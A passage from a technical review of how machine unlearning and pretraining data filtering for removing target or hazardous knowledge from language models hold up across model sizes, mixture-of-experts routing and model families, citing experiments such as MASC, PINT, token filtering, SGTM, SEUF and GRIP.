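Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, used the same Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and got a different result. They fine-tuned each model on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, and then unlearned a part of it. Before and after unlearning, they scored how far the wording of the model's answers overlapped with the correct answers, both on the original questions and on paraphrased ones. To each set of scores they fitted a power law in the number of parameters N:

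$$s(N)=C\,N^{a}$$

Before unlearning, the exponent *a* was 0.269 for the original questions, which measure verbatim memory, and 0.111 for the paraphrases. The largest model is 14 times the size of the smallest, and over that range the fitted verbatim score doubles (14^0.269 ≈ 2.03) while the paraphrase score rises by about a third. Larger models therefore had more to unlearn, especially verbatim text.

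After unlearning, that difference had mostly gone. The exponents for the two forget scores were between −0.041 and 0.019, a fitted change of at most about 10% across the whole range. The exponents for retained utility were 0.149 and 0.157, so that score rose by about half. But it measures what each model could do after unlearning, and larger models are generally more capable, so the rise doesn't show that unlearning did them less damage.

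Di Gennaro and colleagues obtained this pattern with two methods, SimNPO and their own method, MASC. SimNPO normally runs for a number of steps that the developer sets in advance, whereas MASC stops automatically. A fixed number of steps might be too few for a larger model, so the stopping rule is worth examining.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. MASC takes an answer from the forget set and shows the model the correct text up to a given token *y*. It then compares the logit *z* of that token with those of a set S, the *k* strongest alternatives:

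$$p=\frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y}+\sum_{v\in S}e^{z_v}}$$

A token counts as suppressed if its *p* is at most a threshold ρ. Training lowers *p* only for tokens above or just below the threshold, while a second term penalises changes in behaviour on the retain set. At intervals, MASC draws 8 to 16 examples from the forget set and calculates the average share of their tokens still above the threshold. Training stops once this share falls to a tolerance α.

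For TOFU, the settings were ρ = 0.70, α = 0.475 and *k* = 10, so training stopped once no more than 47.5% of the sampled tokens were still dominant. Training took about 80 steps and 88 seconds on Llama-2 7B, compared with 542 seconds for SimNPO.

The rule also gives a limit on verbatim reproduction. If at least a share 1 − α of the T tokens in an answer are suppressed, then

$$\Pr(\text{exact answer})\;\le\;\rho^{\lceil(1-\alpha)T\rceil}$$

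The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each suppressed token contributes a factor of at most ρ, and every other token at most 1. The bound of ρ holds because leaving most of the vocabulary out of the comparison can only raise a token's measured probability. With ρ = 0.7, a 20-token answer must have at least 11 suppressed tokens, so its probability is at most 0.7¹¹, or about 2%. For 40 tokens, the limit is about 0.06%.

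This formula doesn't depend on the size of the model, which makes it attractive for a certificate, but it covers less than it seems to. The stopping rule uses an average over a small sample, so an individual answer can have far more dominant tokens than the tolerance allows, which weakens the limit for that answer. The limit also applies only to output drawn at random from the model's probabilities. A token with a probability of 70% is still the model's first choice, so a user who sets the model to always pick the most probable token could recover the entire answer. The formula also doesn't restrict paraphrases, as Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge.

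Meeting the threshold may also represent different amounts of forgetting on different models. Widening the comparison on TOFU from 10 alternatives to 1,000 made training stop after 74 steps instead of 82, and raised the overlap with the correct answers from 0.30 to about 0.64. The extra alternatives made the condition easier to meet, so the model forgot less before training stopped. A larger model might spread its probability over the alternatives differently from a small one, so a developer who applies the rule to a new model size would have to check how much forgetting a pass represents.

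The largest model in this group of experiments is Llama-3-70B, which Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) treated with a method called PINT in *Forget What Comes Next*. Before a language model predicts a token, it condenses the preceding text into an internal representation. If the representations for the forget set contain no information about the next token, the model can reproduce that text only by guessing. PINT trains the model to reduce the statistical dependence between these representations and the next token, measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero when they are independent. A second loss term keeps the representations of the retain set close to the original ones.

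They applied this to hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and tested it with WMDP-Cyber, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. The model's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 27.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost about nine-tenths of its advantage over chance. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, went from 75.2% to 75.0%. The figures are averages over three seeds.

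This shows that a much larger model than those in most unlearning research can be brought close to chance on a standard test with almost no loss of general knowledge. But the evidence at 70B is only multiple-choice scores. Shkabrii and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge only in a 1-billion-parameter model, by training a simple classifier to read the forgotten tokens from its internal states. PINT left fewer of these tokens readable than any other method tested. Nobody has reported this test or a relearning test on the 70B model, so its knowledge may have been suppressed rather than removed.

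The 70B result is also a single data point. The researchers ran the same cybersecurity test on Zephyr, a 7B model, but it comes from another model family, so the two results don't show a trend with size.

### What could explain the disagreement

The choice of test probably explains some of it. In the biography experiment, the direct questions and the biographies gave opposite impressions of the same models. Di Gennaro and colleagues compared model sizes only by the wording of answers to questions, including paraphrased ones, so their forget scores could stay level even if residual knowledge rises with size.

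Another of their results makes this a concern for SimNPO. On a benchmark built from the Harry Potter books, SimNPO reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's verbatim reproduction score from 99.70 to zero. When they then rounded the model's weights to 4 bits each, a common way to reduce the memory a model needs, the score rose back to 71.27. With MASC, it stayed below 1. The text was evidently still in the weights after SimNPO, and rounding was enough to expose it. They did not repeat this test at other sizes, so nobody knows whether the amount of hidden text grows with the model.

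Yet the choice of test can't explain everything, because Kwon et al. and Zaradoukas et al. also relied largely on answers to questions and found more knowledge left in larger models.

Level scores are also hard to interpret because a larger model writes answers that share more words with the correct one even when it doesn't know the fact. Before any training on TOFU, the Qwen2.5 models could not have known its invented authors, yet their overlap scores on the original questions were 0.198 at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.425 at 7 billion. After unlearning, the scores were around 0.4 at every size. That is about twice the score before training for the 0.5-billion model and about equal to it for the 7-billion model, which would suggest that the larger models forgot more completely.

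This comparison isn't quite fair either, because fine-tuning on the rest of TOFU teaches a model how the answers are usually phrased. A Llama-2 7B model trained on TOFU without the forget set scored about 0.40. The right reference would be a model of each size trained the same way, but the size comparison doesn't include these models.

The origin of the knowledge may also explain the different results. The TOFU facts came from a short round of fine-tuning, whereas the knowledge of famous people came from pretraining, a difference that mattered in Deeb and Roger's tests. Model family can't explain the difference between MASC's and PURGE's results, since both ran on Qwen2.5. However, two other results don't fit the pattern that fine-tuned facts are equally easy to remove at every size while pretraining knowledge gets harder to remove in larger models. The LLaVA models also learned about the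 people in their experiment through fine-tuning, but the larger model kept far more of that knowledge. PINT brought Llama-3-70B's cybersecurity test score close to chance, even though that knowledge came from pretraining. Nobody has taught the same facts through both pretraining and fine-tuning to models of several sizes and then unlearned them.

The settings look like the best explanation for the LLaVA result. Both sizes got the same treatment and the larger model changed less, so the 13B model seems to have needed a stronger edit than the 7B model. The settings may also explain the biography result, where the search instead led to weaker edits for the larger GPT-2 models.

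Krishnan and colleagues also unlearned real facts from OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public. They used learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, 16 to 100 times lower than for their small models, and during tuning the model collapsed more often than it forgot successfully. OLMo differs from the small models in more than size, so size may not be the only cause. Still, if a developer reuses an old setting on a new model, the model could collapse rather than just forget too little.

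A fair comparison of model sizes would vary the strength of the edit at each size and plot forgetting against damage. Shkabrii and colleagues used this approach to compare unlearning methods, testing about 2,400 settings in roughly 2,000 hours on H100 processors, but they did not compare model sizes.

Adaptive stopping is the weakest of these explanations. If MASC's forget scores were similar across model sizes because it trains each model until a condition is met, SimNPO should have left more knowledge in the larger models, and it didn't. This argument would be strong if both methods had used the same settings at every size. However, the researchers do not report the settings for each size, and tuning SimNPO separately for each one could also have evened out its scores. They also did not test whether MASC's scores would diverge if it ran for a fixed number of steps at several sizes.

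So no experiment has isolated the effect of size from the settings, the origin of the knowledge or the stopping rule. Such an experiment would use models from a single family at three or more sizes, with the same invented facts planted in the pretraining data of each. The researchers would adjust the strength of the edit at each size so that every model lost the same proportion of its retained ability. They would then retrain the models on some of the forgotten facts and measure the recovery rate on the others. If recovery still increased with size, larger models would be harder to unlearn, and redundant storage would be a more convincing explanation. If it didn't, tuning would explain most of the reported difficulty. Pretraining the models would be the expensive part, but the biography experiment shows that it is affordable at least up to a few hundred million parameters.

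### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

A small model can stand in for a large one only if its results predict the large model's results closely enough to tell whether the large model will meet the acceptance criteria. None of the five groups made such a prediction and then checked it.

The LLaVA figures show that unlearning results at one model size may not hold at another. Suppose the acceptance criteria allow at most 25% of target answers to remain and require at least 60% of retained answers to survive. At 7B, NPO passes on forgetting, with 21.79% of target answers remaining, but fails on retention, with 50.45% of retained answers surviving. At 13B the figures are 36.07% and 62.95%, so both verdicts are reversed, even though the model has less than twice as many parameters. A developer who tested only the 7B model and assumed the results would carry over would have been wrong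 on both criteria.

A trend fitted to several model sizes is better than a result from a single small model, but the available trends are too weak to rely on. On Qwen2.5, forget scores stay roughly level across the four sizes tested, and the power law explains less than half of their variation. A poor fit is natural when there is hardly any trend to explain, so it isn't a fault in the experiment. But the scatter between sizes is larger than the trend, and extending the line to 70 billion parameters would mean predicting the result for a model ten times the size of the largest one tested. A developer could reasonably treat that prediction as a working hypothesis, but not as evidence that the larger model will pass.

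Small models are more useful for finding what can go wrong. The biography experiment cost little by current standards, and it revealed a specific failure, in which a model can't answer a question but can still finish a sentence containing the answer. A developer can look for the same failure in a model a thousand times larger. Small models are also good for comparing forget sets, running many random seeds and discarding methods that only suppress answers. They are less suitable for choosing the edit strength, since it changed with model size in the biography experiment and probably should have changed in the LLaVA one.

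A developer can save compute by choosing every setting on a model with 1 billion parameters, carrying the settings over to 8 billion, and searching again only for the learning rate. That search is a small revalidation, because the developer runs the pipeline several times on the 8-billion-parameter model, measures forgetting and retained ability after each run, and picks the learning rate that gives the best result. If the model then passes, it does so partly because the learning rate was tuned at 8 billion parameters. The result supports a pipeline that includes a rule for retuning the learning rate, but it doesn't show that the settings from the small model would have worked unchanged.

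Searching over the learning rate alone still takes much less work than starting again. It has four values to try, while a search over four learning rates and six retain weights, like the one for the GPT-2 models, has 24 combinations. Using the shorter search means assuming that the retain weight, the layers to edit, the forget set and the stopping rule all carry over. The runs at 8 billion parameters test this assumption only indirectly. If one of the learning rates meets all the criteria, the other settings were good enough for that model, but if none does, the developer can't tell which of them caused the failure.

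The developer should also choose the learning rate with one set of questions and apply the acceptance criteria to another. Reporting the best of several scores on the same questions makes the pipeline look better than it is, because the best score is partly luck. The final test should include a search for residual knowledge, since a learning rate chosen for its scores on direct questions might be the one that hides the knowledge best. If no learning rate passes, the developer should next tune the retain weight as well, which Krishnan and colleagues also changed when they went from 50 million parameters to 124 million.

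## Does removal during pretraining get stronger or weaker with scale?

A developer who filters pretraining data instead of unlearning a finished model has to apply the filter again for every new model. The evidence on scale is more consistent for filtering than for unlearning after training. Several groups have found that filtering puts larger models further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the filtered subject. But a large filtered model can still know more about that subject than a small filtered one, so whether filtering gets stronger with scale depends on which models are compared.

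### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous capabilities. They wanted models that were bad at medicine but still good at related subjects such as biology. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

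For document filtering, they had a language model label a sample of documents as medical or not, and trained a small classifier on those labels. They then deleted every document in the corpus that the classifier scored above a threshold. This wastes non-medical text because many documents contain both kinds. The classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in them were medical. The filter also left some medical text in the corpus, since only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

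Token filtering works on individual words and word pieces. To label tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into features that people can often describe in words. They chose 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activation to cover whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". Running this process over the full corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained a small classifier to predict the labels.

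They tried two ways of using the labels in pretraining. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. On models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reached the same loss on medical text as document filtering, with less damage to performance on biology.

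### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, giving each roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of compute at its size. They expressed the filter's effect as a compute slowdown. First, they plotted the unfiltered models' loss on medical text against training compute. They then took the loss of a filtered model trained with compute C and used the plot to find the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss. The slowdown is

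$$S(C)=\frac{C}{C_b}$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, it was above 7,000 for token removal and around 30 for document filtering.

A 7,000-fold cut in compute is equivalent to an 84-fold cut in model size (√7,000 ≈ 84). In this kind of training, the amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters would, and the document-filtered model about as well as one with 330 million. After training to answer multiple-choice questions, the token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while its biology score fell only slightly.

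The 7,000 figure is less certain than the 30. By the same arithmetic, the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/890 of the largest model's compute. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore seems to require extrapolating the unfiltered curve to about one-eighth of the smallest model's compute.

### The same trend under two acceptance criteria

By definition, a filtered model trained with compute C matches an unfiltered one trained with C/S(C). To see how both quantities change with scale, suppose that loss on medical text follows a power law in compute, with exponent α for unfiltered models and β for filtered ones:

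$$L_{\text{unfiltered}}=A\,C^{-\alpha},\qquad L_{\text{filtered}}=B\,C^{-\beta}$$

Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{C}{S(C)}=\left(\frac{A}{B}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\beta/\alpha},\qquad S(C)\propto C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

Rathi and Radford found a smaller exponent for filtered models, so the slowdown grows with scale. But C/S(C) also grows as long as β is above zero. C/S(C) could fall only if the slowdown grew faster than compute, which would mean that larger filtered models predicted medical text worse than smaller ones.

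With document filtering, the compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered one at medicine rose at least about 30-fold across the series. The published figures show this even without the exponents. The largest model used 890 times the compute of the smallest. Its slowdown was 30, so an unfiltered model could match it with about 30 times the smallest model's compute. The smallest filtered model can't have matched an unfiltered model trained with more than its own compute, unless filtering out medical text made it better at medicine.

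The result for token filtering is less clear-cut. The largest filtered model matched the medical loss of an unfiltered model trained with about an eighth of the smallest model's compute. That equivalent compute therefore rose with scale only if the slowdown at 61 million parameters was already more than eightfold. The exponents imply that it was, since the filtered models' medical loss still fell with size, though more slowly than the unfiltered models' did.

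An acceptance criterion can use either quantity. A relative criterion sets a minimum slowdown, while an absolute criterion sets a maximum level of knowledge, such as that of a particular unfiltered model. Suppose a small model trained with 1 unit of compute has a slowdown of 100, and a large one trained with 100 units has a slowdown of 1,000. Their knowledge of the removed material then matches that of unfiltered models trained with 0.01 and 0.1 units, respectively. Only the large model meets a relative criterion that requires a slowdown of at least 500, and only the small model meets an absolute criterion that allows at most the knowledge of an unfiltered model trained with 0.05 units.

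In protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text, filtering out viral proteins lowered performance on them more in larger models, but the largest filtered model still did better on them than the smallest filtered model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. They measured how well the models' predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the two gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

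For hazardous knowledge, the absolute criterion should decide whether a model passes, because the model's usefulness to an attacker depends on what it can do, regardless of how it compares with an unfiltered model that nobody released. The slowdown is still worth tracking, because a drop from one model to the next suggests that the filter is working less well than before.

### Gradient masking and leakage

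Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, and their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels 11% of the time. A stricter threshold can compensate if the model is large enough to learn the retained subjects from less text. However, Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

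Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, proposed a method that tolerates missed labels better. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) reserves a small part of the network for the target knowledge and deletes that part after training. In their first experiment, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

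- Text labelled as target knowledge updates only the reserved part.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved part switched off, so the model learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled target text also mostly updates that part. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly each kind of text updated each set of weights. Deleting the reserved part therefore also removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled target text.

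They call the remainder leakage. To measure it, they trained ordinary models on all the safe text plus varying amounts of target text, which showed how much target text produces a given loss. They then found the amount that matched the SGTM model's loss and divided it by the amount of unlabelled target text that the SGTM model had seen:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{target tokens giving an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled target tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

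The experiment used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage, the ratio of the second count to the first, was about 0.007. Under this definition, filtering always has a leakage of 1, because a filtered model learns from missed text in the ordinary way.

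Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. At 64 million, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. But leakage is another relative measure. Shilov and colleagues increased the training text along with model size, so the largest model saw roughly eight times as much unlabelled Spanish as the smallest at the same labelling rate. Its total exposure would be lower only if leakage had fallen more than eightfold. They also kept the reserved part the same size, so its share of the network shrank as the models grew. The trend might not apply if a developer enlarged that part in proportion to the model.

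They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. SGTM gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining knowledge than filtering did, but the model learned general knowledge about 5 or 6% more slowly. They ran this test at only one model size.

### Larger models and the cost of retraining

The largest filtered language model with published recovery tests in this group of studies has 6.9 billion parameters. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained it for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering out hazardous biology rather than a harmless substitute topic. Maiwald and colleagues report that recovering the lost performance took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, or 305 million tokens. According to Rathi and Radford, the model resisted such retraining ten times as well as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that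 an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the filtering for less than $100. Filtering can therefore work on a model of several billion parameters, but we can't infer a trend with scale from a single model size.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) later compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology in the training data and filtering out other specialist subjects. Relative to unfiltered models, larger filtered models learned the excluded subjects less well and resisted retraining more strongly, while their general and virology performance held steady. The paper suggests that filtering has a weak effect in small models because most of what they learn about any subject is general language structure, which they can pick up from the remaining text.

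The amount of fine-tuning needed to undo a filter changes less consistently with scale. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until its loss on such papers matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. They also tested suppression, which adds occasional gradient ascent on the removed documents during pretraining, and RMU, which they applied to the filtered model afterwards. The table shows the number of fine-tuning tokens needed, in millions.

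| Method | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression improved most with size, but the settings changed for the largest model (the last column). Glarou and Jaggi reduced the suppression strength from 5 to 3 and raised the share of tokens that token filtering removed from 15% to 20%. They did this to keep general performance comparable across sizes, but part of the rise for token filtering may come from removing more tokens.

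Whether removal appears to get stronger or weaker with scale can also depend on the unit used to measure recovery. For document filtering, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell by about a quarter between the smallest and largest models, but the compute needed rose about sevenfold because larger models use more compute per token. As a share of the pretraining text, the tokens needed fell by a factor of about twelve. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share rose with size in protein models, but they trained every model on the same amount of data, whereas Glarou and Jaggi gave larger models more. Even for the largest protein model, recovery required at most about $80 of computing time.

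All these tests also stop when the filtered model matches its unfiltered counterpart, so the target rises with model size. An absolute criterion would instead set a fixed level of dangerous capability, and the test would measure how much retraining is needed to reach it. A larger filtered model may start closer to that level, so it could need less retraining than a smaller one, even if it takes longer to match its counterpart.

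### Using the trend to make a prediction

None of these trends extends to models as large as the leading commercial ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists scaling data curation across model sizes as an open question. For gradient routing, the family of methods that includes SGTM, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a previous maximum of 5 billion parameters. Its own runs used models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but they added trainable parts to models that had already finished pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, so a trend for all of medicine may not hold for a handful of dangerous procedures.

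Trends can also break within the tested range. *Modular Pretraining* tested a method that stores each specialist subject in its own removable module. In the largest model, with 5 billion parameters, the method retained more than its trend predicted. The researchers attributed this to an interaction between model size and the method's settings. The deviation was favourable, but a developer relying on the trend would have predicted the result incorrectly.

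Suppose a developer has filtered a model with 8 billion parameters and plans one with 70 billion. If both follow the compute-optimal recipe, the larger one uses about 77 times as much compute (8.75² ≈ 77). The slowdown would have to grow 77-fold to keep target knowledge at the same absolute level, far more than the trends above suggest. The developer should therefore expect the larger model to have more target knowledge, and should estimate how much before training it. If the estimate is above the absolute limit, the filter needs to change before the run begins.

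If the estimate is below the limit, the developer still has to test the new model, but the comparison can take fairly little compute. With a slowdown of 30, the matching unfiltered model needs only a thirtieth of the compute, and with a larger slowdown even less, so measuring the slowdown doesn't require an unfiltered model with 70 billion parameters. The developer can also compare target loss with the prediction at checkpoints during pretraining, to catch a faulty filter early. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer who discovers the fault late in the run can't fix it by filtering the remaining text.

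## Does the evidence carry over to another architecture or model family?

A developer can apply a pretraining filter without knowing the model's architecture, because the filter works on text. Unlearning after training changes the network itself, so it can depend on the architecture. Moving from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model is a large architectural change, and researchers have found a specific way unlearning can go wrong there. Moving between dense families, such as from Llama to Qwen, is a smaller change, but developers still can't reuse all of their settings.

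### How unlearning can hide knowledge behind the router

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer scores every expert for each incoming token, and only the K experts with the highest scores process it. If *u* is the token's internal representation, Θ the router's weights and *Eᵢ* the *i*-th expert, then

$$s=\text{softmax}(\Theta u),\qquad \text{output}=u+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K} s_i\,E_i(u)$$

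DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, chooses 6 of 64 experts for each token.

Unlearning can therefore reduce the forget loss in two ways. Suppose questions about malware go mainly to experts 3 and 17, which hold the relevant knowledge. Training can change those experts so that they no longer produce the answers. It can also lower the scores the router gives them, so that the questions go to experts 5 and 40 instead. The model then fails the questions while experts 3 and 17 still hold the answers. Further training makes things worse, because the forget loss now acts on experts 5 and 40, which may be needed for grammar or arithmetic.

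Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRIP* that ordinary training favours changing the router, because the router is one small matrix that controls access to every expert in the layer. In their experiments, the router's gradients were larger than the experts'.

Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, had already observed the shift between experts. They applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU to two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and two dense ones, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Even after tuning each combination, most of the unlearned mixture-of-experts models had lost more general ability and forgotten less of the hazardous knowledge than the dense models. To find out why, they recorded which experts processed the hazardous text. Before unlearning, 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite processed most of it. During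 gradient ascent, the overlap between the original experts and the ones in use fell steadily, as did the forget loss.

One of their control experiments shows that a model can score low on hazardous questions while keeping any hazardous knowledge stored in its experts. They used gradient ascent to change only the routers in Qwen1.5-MoE, leaving the experts' weights untouched. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 41.9% to 25.3%, about what guessing would give with four options. General ability also fell, from 59.8% to 29.8%, so an acceptance test for retained ability would have caught this model. The test might not catch a milder case, in which the routers bypass a few experts and the rest of the model still works.

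Freezing the router doesn't stop the shift, because the router's choice in each layer depends on the output of earlier layers, where unlearning has changed the experts. When Zhuang and colleagues trained only the experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, general ability still fell to 32.4%. Zhu and colleagues got a similar result with RMU on the newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. Accuracy on retained material was 32% with a frozen router and 35% with an unconstrained one.

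### Two remedies for mixture-of-experts models

Zhuang and colleagues' method, SEUF, runs the original model on a sample of the forget set and finds the expert with the highest average router score. It then trains only that expert and the part of the router that scores it. An extra loss term penalises the router for moving away from the chosen expert. The method changes about 0.06% of the parameters in these two models, and it can be combined with any of the usual forget losses.

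The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the four losses. Before unlearning, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 41.9 on hazardous questions and 59.8 on general ones, and DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 38.0 and 55.5.

| Model and method | Hazardous, alone | Hazardous, with SEUF | General, alone | General, with SEUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, gradient ascent | 29.5 | 29.9 | 33.9 | 50.1 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU | 26.1 | 25.4 | 35.6 | 53.5 |
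| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, gradient ascent | 24.6 | 27.0 | 31.5 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, RMU | 25.3 | 28.6 | 45.4 | 54.2 |

SEUF preserved much more general ability in all four cases, but its effect on forgetting varied. If the acceptance criterion allowed at most 27.5% accuracy on hazardous questions, RMU with SEUF would pass on Qwen1.5-MoE and fail on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, while gradient ascent with SEUF would do the reverse. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so a pipeline validated on one model of this type may fail on another.

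The two groups disagree about whether changing one expert is enough. Zhuang and colleagues found that changing more experts reduced general accuracy further. At about the same level of forgetting, DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy was 51.0% after they changed one expert, 46.5% after six in the same layer and 25.7% after six in different layers. Zhu and colleagues object that the other experts that originally handled the hazardous questions may still hold some of the answers.

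Their own method, GRIP, lets unlearning change every expert but limits what it can do to the router. Each expert *j* has its own row of router weights, θⱼ, and its raw score for an input *x* is θⱼ·x. For inputs from the retain set, the change in that row must satisfy

$$\Delta\theta_j\cdot x=0\ \text{ if the router chose expert } j \text{ for } x,\qquad \Delta\theta_j\cdot x\le\tau_j(x)\ \text{ otherwise}$$

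The margin τⱼ(x) is the gap between expert *j*'s score and the lowest score among the chosen experts. Suppose three experts score 2.0, 1.5 and 0.9, and the router chooses two. The first two scores must stay the same, while the third can fall freely or rise by up to 0.6. The router therefore still chooses the same two experts, but unlearning is less constrained than if all three scores were fixed.

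Checking these conditions on the whole retain set at every step would take too much computation, so GRIP applies them to the current small batch. Another version needs less computation. It runs unlearning without constraints, then adjusts the router once, by least squares, to restore its original scores on the retain set. The table compares both versions with simpler treatments, all using RMU on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

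| Treatment of the router | Hazardous accuracy (%) | Retained accuracy (%) | Routing stability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 26 | 35 | 0.43 | 1.00× |
| Frozen weights | 26 | 32 | 0.57 | 1.00× |
| All scores fixed on retained text | 38 | 68 | 0.96 | 1.67× |
| GRIP during training | 24 | 65 | 0.96 | 1.71× |
| GRIP after training | 28 | 66 | 0.99 | 1.21× |

Routing stability is the number of experts the router chose both before and after unlearning, divided by the number it chose at either time. Across four forget losses and two benchmarks, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.45 without GRIP and was at least 0.94 with it. If the router chooses eight experts in a layer, a stability of 0.21 means only about three stayed the same.

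Zhu and colleagues measured stability on the retain set, whereas Zhuang and colleagues tracked expert choice on the forget set. High stability shows that ordinary questions still reach their usual experts, but not where hazardous questions go. Zhu and colleagues therefore also needed to test for knowledge in the experts that the router had stopped using.

They took hazardous questions whose routing had shifted and forced the unlearned model to use the original experts. Without any remedy, accuracy rose from 26% to 37%. After SEUF it rose from 25% to 33%, which supports their objection to changing only one expert. After GRIP it rose from 24% to 27%, still close to guessing. The GRIP result is for the version that limits the router during training, so a developer who prefers the version that needs less compute should run this test on it too. The developer also needs a relearning test, because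 forcing the old route shows only what the experts can produce with their current weights.

GRIP also worked on Qwen1.5-MoE, the model from the earlier SEUF experiments. Retained accuracy was 61–63% for GRIP with RMU and 53% for SEUF, at similar levels of forgetting. GRIP kept 86–90% of the original score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, compared with 66% for unlearning without limits. But a 10–14% loss would still fail an acceptance criterion that allows 5%.

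### Carrying settings between dense families

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest record of which settings carry over to another model family. Its method, GUARD-IT, changes activations while the model answers and leaves the weights alone, so it suppresses knowledge rather than removing it, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. GUARD-IT has only four main settings, and the paper reports what happened to each when the researchers moved from Llama to Gemma and Qwen.

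The first setting is the threshold of a gate. A small separate text encoder compares the user's question with the topics in the forget set, and GUARD-IT acts only if the similarity is at least 0.55. The second is how to summarise a document's activations, which GUARD-IT does by averaging over its tokens. The other two are the layer where it acts and the strength α of the change. In that layer, it replaces the activation *h* with

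$$h'=\|h\|\,\frac{h-\alpha\hat v}{\|h-\alpha\hat v\|}$$

The vector *v̂* points towards the content to forget. Its length matches the typical length of the model's activations, so a given α should turn an activation by a similar angle in any model.

The threshold and the averaging carried over unchanged. The layer number changed, but the layer was still about a quarter of the way through the network. The strength had to be recalibrated. The table gives the results for forgetting 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors. A higher forgetting score means the model reproduces less of the target material, and the reference score comes from a model that was never trained on those authors.

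| Model | Layer | Strength α | Forgetting score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 of 16 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 of 28 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 9 of 35 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11 of 42 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 6 of 24 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
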